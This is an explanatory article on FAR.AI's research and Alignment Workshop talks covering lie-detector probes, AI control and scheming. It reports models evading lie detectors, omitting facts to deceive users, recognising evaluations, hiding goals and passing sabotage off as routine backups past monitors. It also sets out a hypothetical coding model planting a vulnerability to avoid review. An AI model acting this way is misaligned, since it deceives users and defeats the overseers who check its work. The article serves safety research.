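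A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained much of the mechanism and showed that researchers could read the plan directly, without probes. The network's memory contains 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from that square. Some channels hold moves due soon and others hold later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

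Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

The network starts with short pieces of path, which its weights extend one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase the dead end, which lets another route replace it. When two pieces of path conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This looks more like a search than the 2024 study suggested, although the researchers did not show that a path's strength measures how good the plan is.

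Using what they had learned, the researchers multiplied the network's path-extending weights by 1.4. This allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four other networks, trained separately, had similar channels and weights.

Few networks that plan have been explained in this much detail, but this one has only 1.29 million parameters, and 21 of its 96 channels still had no clear meaning. The largest language model in FAR.AI's work on lie detectors is about 300,000 times bigger. A lie detector needs much less than a full explanation, since it only has to tell from the activations whether the model is lying.

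### Lie detectors in training

Developers often train language models on human choices between pairs of answers. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may prefer a confident lie to an honest answer, and the model then learns to lie. Experts would catch more lies, but having them check every answer costs too much. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a compromise called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), in which a lie detector decides which answers the experts see.

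The developer trains a probe on a set of answers labelled truthful or deceptive. The probe then scores the answers in the main training data. Answers that score above a threshold go to a trusted, expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one. The developer then trains the reward model on the reviewers' preferences.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested SOLiD on much larger models. They simulated the reviewers by giving a truthful answer a score of 1, a lie that the detector missed a score of 2, and a lie that it flagged a score of −1. The chance that the reviewers prefer the lie is

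P = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

which gives about 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. A detector that misses many lies therefore produces training data that rewards lying.

The experiments used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an AI system is helping an activist organise a protest against a technology company and has information that the activist's personal data has leaked to that company. When the activist asks how the planning is going, a truthful answer mentions the leak. One trained model's answer only praised the plans, and the detector flagged it. Another model's answer covered police patrols and counter-protesters but also left out the leak, and the detector gave it a score close to zero.

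With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The 99% applies only to lies already in the dataset. The rates of undetected deception can be far above 1% because they cover new answers that each model wrote after training, which were scored at a separate fixed threshold. The trend was clear whenever the detector caught at least 80% of the lies in the dataset, even without the largest model, which the researchers ran only once. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

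Some of the fall from 34% to 14% probably reflects the starting models rather than the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger language models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. This made up for the fact that, at lower detection rates, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies.

The method is brittle when the detector is used on data unlike its training data. In their blog post on the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared false alarm rates for detectors set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. These detectors still kept undetected deception low, but at the higher rates experts would have to review around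 half of the honest answers, and the savings would disappear. A similar problem arose when a detector trained on other models' writing was used to judge a model's own.

A cheaper version of SOLiD avoids the need for experts during training by rejecting every flagged answer. It did about as well as the standard version, with 10% to 20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. According to the blog post, many false alarms could undermine this result, but in the paper's one test of that situation, the cheaper version still worked with a false alarm rate as high as 50%.

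*Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's 2025 post on the original study, explains that training against a detector can teach a model to evade it instead of being honest. DolusChat is also an easy test in one respect, because the conversation always contains the facts that expose the lie, so another model could catch it just by reading the text. A detector would be most useful when only the model has the information needed to expose the lie.

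### Can a detector tell what a model believes?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reported on this harder case two weeks before FAR.AI published its scaling results. The team built 13 test models that had learned to hide particular beliefs. They confirmed each belief by reading the model's written reasoning and checking that the belief carried over to new tasks. They did this because many earlier test models did not clearly believe the opposite of what they said, which made lie-detection results hard to interpret.

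They compared four detectors: a judge that read the written reasoning, a classifier based on the probabilities the model gave to its words, and two probes. On 31 open-weight models that were simply prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, which agrees with FAR.AI's scaling result. On the 13 test models, though, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, and it had an advantage because the team had chosen beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning.

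Cooney and colleagues concluded that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". In a post about the study, also titled *Did you lie?*, they write that lie detection is far from fulfilling the hope that it could become a core part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. SOLiD doesn't require as reliable a detector, because it can still improve training data when the detector makes some mistakes.

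FAR.AI had a more encouraging result in October. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, an honest or dishonest answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the model's reply to that question is either true or false. Their most powerful probe reads activations from several layers and many words, whereas SOLiD's probe reads them at a single point.

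They tested the probe in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, nobody could tell from the text which denials were lies. The probe gave a lie a higher score than an honest denial 99.5% of the time. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

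This shows that probes can work where the institute's probes had failed, but it doesn't overturn the institute's conclusion. If one denial in a thousand were a lie, a detector with those error rates would raise more than 30 false alarms for every lie it caught. It could pick out cases for closer investigation, but one alarm would be poor evidence that a model was lying. Also, researchers had planted the hidden goals, and a goal that a model developed by itself might look different inside the network.

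Probes can also monitor AI agents. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden side task, the best probe scored 98.7% on the same ranking measure, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. The difference is small, but the probe takes far less compute to run. Monitors that also read an agent's reasoning might do better, though they depend on the agent reporting its reasoning honestly.

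The probes detect statements that a model believes to be false, which are only one kind of deception. Anthropic has pointed out on its Alignment Science Blog that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. The training data are also narrow. Only 5.5% of the FIBS transcripts include reasoning, and most come from simple or artificial situations. In November 2026, FAR.AI released SynthDeception, a dataset of more realistic but still entirely synthetic scenarios in which agents work in several fields. FAR.AI used it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

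## What happens at the Alignment Workshops, and what do the talks say?

Chris Cundy presented FAR.AI's research on lie detectors at the Alignment Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. FAR.AI runs these workshops, but most speakers come from AI companies, universities, governments and other nonprofits, so the talks also show how the wider field's concerns changed between 2023 and 2026.

### Format and records

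A workshop lasts one or two days. Five of the eight so far took place alongside a large machine-learning conference. People who want to attend fill in a form on FAR.AI's *Events* page, and the organisers choose whom to invite. The programme includes invited talks, panels, lightning talks of about five minutes, and time to meet privately. The Singapore workshop also had office hours, and nearly 100 people stayed in Vienna for an informal second day.

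Most of these conversations have no public record. According to the event page *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), everything is off the record unless a participant agrees otherwise or a speaker in the main room chooses to speak publicly. FAR.AI posts recorded talks on its YouTube channel and its website, where many have transcripts.

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organised the first workshop, according to Ngo's *Alignment Workshop talks* (2023). FAR.AI took over with the second. Its report *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) names it as the host, and the foundation Good Ventures lists a $166,500 grant to FAR.AI for the event. The attendance figure for San Francisco comes from Ngo, and the others come from FAR.AI.

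| Date | Place | Attendance | Leading speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | San Francisco | 80 | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Chris Olah |
| December 2023 | New Orleans | 149 | Yoshua Bengio, Shane Legg, Gillian Hadfield |
| July 2024 | Vienna | 129 | Jan Leike, Stuart Russell, Nicholas Carlini |
| October 2024 | Santa Cruz | 160 | Anca Dragan, Beth Barnes, Buck Shlegeris |
| April 2025 | Singapore | over 150 | Yoshua Bengio, Owain Evans, Noam Brown |
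| December 2025 | San Diego | over 300 | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Bowman, Marius Hobbhahn |
| March 2026 | London | over 200 | Rohin Shah, Gillian Hadfield, Christopher Summerfield |
| July 2026 | Seoul | nearly 200 | Noam Brown, Stella Biderman, Dylan Hadfield-Menell |

FAR.AI wrote most of the summaries, and they are flattering. In its New Orleans report, it credits the workshop with bringing alignment into the mainstream, but cites only the guest list and good feedback as evidence. *Past Events* quotes Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who calls the series a "go-to event", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who found it exceptionally productive. Both have also served on a workshop's programme committee, Dragan for Santa Cruz (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop*, 2024) and Knox for Vienna.

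*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post on the personal blog of neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, refers readers to the New Orleans talk for an earlier version of the same ideas. This suggests that speakers use the workshops to try out unfinished work, but it doesn't show much about what the audience learned.

The transcripts are better evidence than the summaries, though the archive has gaps and errors. A reader of Ngo's post praised the lightning talks from the second day in San Francisco, but FAR.AI's page for them, *Lightning Talks (Day 2)* (2023), has no transcript. FAR.AI has also mixed up some titles. It lists Jan Leike's 2023 talk as *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and Dragan's 2023 talk as *Optimized Misalignment*, which are the titles of the talks they gave in 2024.

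### Sutskever and Bengio in 2023

The first workshop was meant to interest mainstream machine-learning researchers in alignment. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in the *Opening Remarks* why the two fields had barely interacted. Alignment researchers had started by asking what would happen if an AI could do science and engineering, regardless of what current computers could do. Machine-learning researchers had spent decades with computers too slow for neural networks to do much, so they had learned to expect little. Sutskever thought their pessimism was reasonable in the 1990s but not by the late 2010s.

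Sutskever then argued that alignment becomes harder as training methods change. In supervised learning, a network imitates examples that people have labelled and understand well, such as transcribed speech. A language model learns from a vast amount of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it has learned. As evidence, he pointed out that these models still made things up and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown an unintended personality, "Sydney".

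Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it can find solutions that people neither expect nor understand. AlphaZero did this in board games, where surprises are harmless, but a system pursuing a goal in the real world could do damage. An AI might also write 100,000 lines of code, too many for people to check easily. Or it might behave well in training only to get through it, like the AI Sutskever imagined that trains as a doctor but really wants to be a YouTuber.

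Sutskever's talk contained no experiments, and it overstated the role of reinforcement learning. He said that every stunning example of creativity in AI came from reinforcement learning, but he had just praised image generators, which did not depend on it. The concern about code has held up better. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), Maja Trębacz of OpenAI asked how human checking could keep pace with AI-written code, and described how the company uses a model to review all its internal code changes.

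In his New Orleans talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed a technical solution to one part of the problem. More capable systems are better at finding where a learned reward differs from what people want, which makes them more dangerous. Bengio wanted a method in which more computing power would make the system safer.

In a thought experiment, a robot faces two doors and has two equally likely theories that fit everything it has seen. Under the first theory, going left kills people and going right wins some cake. Under the second, going left wins the cake and going right does nothing. A robot that picks one theory at random has a 50% chance of choosing the second and going left. There is also a 50% chance that the first theory is true, so people die 25% of the time. A robot that considers both theories goes right.

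To apply this more generally, let D be the data, *x* the situation, *a* a possible action and θ a theory of how the world works. The probability of harm is

P(harm | *x*, *a*, D) = Σ P(harm | *x*, *a*, θ) · P(θ | D)

where the sum runs over all theories. The system refuses to act if the result is above a threshold. By Bayes' theorem, P(θ | D) is proportional to R(θ) = P(D | θ) · P(θ), which multiplies how well the theory explains the data by how plausible it was beforehand. R is easy to calculate for one theory, but there are far too many theories to add up.

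Bengio's group therefore trains neural networks called GFlowNets to propose theories in the right proportions. Let π(θ) be the probability that the network proposes θ, and let S be a number learned alongside it. Training tries to make

π(θ) · S = R(θ)

true for every theory, by penalising the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. The probabilities π(θ) add up to 1, so if the equation holds everywhere, S must equal the sum of all the R(θ). Then π(θ) = R(θ)/S, which is exactly P(θ | D). A second network can learn to answer questions such as "how likely is harm?" directly, without adding up the theories each time.

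In practice, the equation will hold only approximately, and the network may miss the one true theory. Bengio was willing to accept a weaker guarantee, that if the network covers every theory people have written down, it should at least recognise any danger that some human would have recognised. But averaging could still hide the one theory that predicts a disaster, so he suggested searching for plausible theories of that kind. The group had so far applied the method only to fairly small problems, such as working out which variables cause which.

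A researcher from MIT doubted that the trained network would cope with kinds of evidence it hadn't seen in training. Bengio replied that large models already generalise well and that this one could output "I don't know" for inputs it couldn't handle. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a safety guarantee can't simply assume that the network will generalise.

### Leike and Dragan in 2024

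In the Vienna talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) asked how to train a model on tasks where nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. He described three experiments from OpenAI, which he had recently left for Anthropic.

In the first, a small model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for a future AI. The researchers trained the small model on half the data with correct labels, used it to label the other half, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. The large model did better than the small one on ordinary language tasks, but barely better on reward modelling, which here meant predicting which answer people would prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that human feedback will stop working well once models are smarter than the people judging them, though he cautioned that a small model differs from a human supervisor.

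In the second experiment, people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and the researchers trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, a gain Leike estimated was equivalent to about 30 times more pretraining compute, but the test bugs were like the ones it had trained on. When people used the critic to judge whether a model's solutions were correct, their accuracy improved on average, but by too little to rule out chance.

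The third experiment trained one model to solve school maths problems and another to write wrong but convincing solutions, while a small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging whether it was right. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people got worse at judging its solutions. But the model whose solutions were easier to check solved fewer problems than it could have.

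*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), FAR.AI's report on the event, mentions none of these experiments, so readers who rely on it would miss the weak result on reward modelling and the inconclusive one with human judges.

Leike also claimed that if developers could get models to use their full abilities on any task, they would have largely solved deception too. The audience was invited to dispute this. His reasoning was that monitors would catch more misbehaviour, and a model working at full capacity would have none left for plotting. Researchers could also train models to deceive as well as possible and test whether their defences caught the deception. But a monitor helps only if misbehaviour is easier to spot than to produce, and the critic experiment had not shown this for people judging code.

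The long-term plan was to build an AI just trustworthy enough to do alignment research, then use its work to align the next one. Stuart Russell, Gleave's former PhD supervisor, told the same workshop that adding safety to existing systems doesn't work and that AI needs formal guarantees from the start. Three months later in Santa Cruz, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a lightning talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated".

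That workshop opened with a talk by Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) described the danger that arises when training gives a model a goal that is not quite what people want and the model can plan well enough to pursue that goal in situations unlike its training.

Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its changes go live in a company's software. It learns to get changes accepted, including some with faults that reviewers miss. Later, the developers let it run experiments without checking every change. It can now best reach its goal by slipping in a vulnerability that will let it make changes without review.

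People often object that a model clever enough to do this would know that nobody wants it, and Dragan agreed that it probably would. In 2015, Dragan had worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards, but a language model now knows that the owner probably wants to keep it. But developers don't know how to turn that knowledge into a training goal. They can't simply ask the model, because its answers change with the wording. In one example, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy, but it accepted the same plan when asked only for yes or no.

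A model that knows people would object to its actions also has a reason to deceive them, because it must hide those actions to succeed. A model that has only misunderstood will act openly, so people can correct it.

Others doubt that reinforcement learning can teach a model such plans well enough. Dragan replied that a model may already learn to plan as people do by learning to predict what they write, and that reinforcement learning would then only need to direct that ability toward a goal. This is a conjecture about language models, though FAR.AI's small Sokoban network did learn to plan without being explicitly trained to.

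Developers can easily reward the wrong thing by accident. If a model hacks a full restaurant's booking system to get a user a table, the user sees only the reservation and approves. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) describes Micah Carroll's finding that models trained on user feedback learned to deceive some users, based on traits the models detected. Gleave also spoke at the workshop about scaling and robustness.

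Dragan recommended that models stay uncertain about what people want, much as Bengio had proposed considering several theories at once. This would stop a model from assuming that if a little persuasion is good, a lot must be better. Dragan acknowledged that this uncertainty would not help if the feedback were consistently wrong.

### Observed misbehaviour in 2025

By 2025, speakers could describe misbehaviour in a wider range of real models. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports a talk by Owain Evans on "emergent misalignment". Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to encourage self-harm and express Nazi sympathies in response to innocent questions, without being trained to do so. The effect appeared across several models and datasets.

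In San Diego, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. The rate was 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. FAR.AI's summary gives these figures but doesn't explain how Apollo measured them. If models behave better when they notice a test, good results will be weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

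Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK's AI Security Institute presented work on AI control, the effort to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. In this work, one team built monitors for coding agents, and another tried to get sabotage past them. After three rounds, 6% of attacks still succeeded when the monitors were limited to wrongly flagging 1% of honest actions. Some attacks worked by passing off sabotage as routine work, such as making a security backup. FAR.AI also runs a separate series on AI control, called ControlConf.

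In two keynotes that year, Bengio developed the idea of an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In New Orleans, he had called the idea incomplete because fighting off hostile AI agents probably takes an agent. In the Singapore keynote, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using this "Scientist AI" to monitor agents and act as a guardrail. In San Diego, he explained how its training data would mark verified facts differently from unverified claims. For example, a post saying that vaccines cause autism would teach the AI about the post's writer, not about vaccines.

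In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio went further and described building an agent on top of the predictor, with similar guarantees of honesty. This would address the doubt from 2023, but it gives up the simplest reason to think the system safe, which was that it would not act.

### Standards and disagreements in 2026

Speakers at the London and Seoul workshops paid more attention to how to tell whether a system is safe. In London, Gleave argued that companies and governments cannot hold each other to account without a shared definition of safety, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, proposed independent organisations to check systems against such standards. At the earlier New Orleans workshop, she had called for a national register of AI systems.

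*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's report on the Seoul workshop, describes Gleave's target as a technical standard that would assure safety with more than 99% confidence. Gleave acknowledged that serious failures are rare, so even a year of testing may reveal little about how often they happen. Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that successive models had become steadily more accurate but hardly more reliable. For example, they handle tool failures well but still have trouble when someone rewords a request.

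Noam Brown of OpenAI showed how a single score can mislead. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking. With equal thinking time, the gap was large. Brown recommended testing models with several amounts of compute and extrapolating, because a model that looks harmless when tested with little compute may be dangerous with more.

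Speakers disagreed about whether researchers are measuring the right thing. Hobbhahn proposed scaling laws for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, to predict which training conditions produce it. At the same workshop, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the AI Security Institute compared research on scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s and warned that its methods may be circular. If researchers assume the intention their experiments are meant to detect, a scaling law based on those experiments would have the same flaw, however precise it was.

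Lu Wang of the University of Michigan presented an experiment in Seoul that partly answers this criticism. Wang gave models instructions that conflicted with their values and varied the stated chance that someone was watching. The difference between their watched and unwatched behaviour grew as that chance rose, so confusion probably doesn't fully explain it. But the models might still have been acting out a familiar story about being watched.

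Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth, also produced mixed results. Sam Bowman had reported in New Orleans that it made judges more accurate. In London, Rory Greig of Google DeepMind found that debate made it harder for a model to manipulate the AI judge that was training it. Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's consistent biases. Both findings can be true because the usefulness of debate depends on how well the judge resists bad arguments.

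In Seoul, Cundy said that models trained with a lie detector can evade it by justifying their cheating in words or by changing the activations that the detector reads. Heavier penalties mostly encouraged such evasion. At some settings, though, the detector led the model to work honestly when it would otherwise have cheated.

Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI presented a way to protect open-weight models by removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Models trained without material on bioweapons did much worse on a biosecurity test, and reversing this by fine-tuning took over ten times as much effort as with any other method. But Stephen Casper of MIT had said in San Diego that even the best techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which a determined attacker could exceed. Biderman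 expects filtering to work for little beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Seoul panel on regulation disagreed about how similar national rules should be. Casper worried that governments were copying a few models of regulation before anyone knew which ones worked. Lisa Soder, who works at the European AI Office but gave her own views, was more comfortable with governments all starting by gathering information, since they faced the same uncertainty. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute wanted more agreement on when a safety evaluation should be mandatory. Many rules base this on training compute because it is easy to measure, but a small specialised model can also be dangerous. Kim would also consider what the model can do, how independently it acts, which tools it has, how widely people use it and how sensitive the field is.

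### The policy conference

FAR.AI also runs Technical Innovations for AI Policy, a conference for officials and technical experts. More than 150 people attended the first one, in Washington in mid-2025. FAR.AI organised it with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. These details come from FAR.AI's press release, which also appears, apparently by mistake, at the top of its *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* report.

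One proposal came from Congressman Bill Foster, whose bill would require advanced chips to verify their location, to make it harder to smuggle them past US export controls. Another was New York's RAISE Act. The version discussed there required leading AI companies to write safety plans and submit to outside audits. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores was among the keynote speakers.

The conference returned to Washington in March 2026. FAR.AI plans to hold the first European edition in Brussels on February 4, 2027, six months after the EU's AI Office gains powers to enforce the AI Act. FAR.AI says the event will introduce policymakers to independent technical experts, though FAR.AI works for the AI Office under contract. The next Washington conference is planned for April 15 and 16, 2027.
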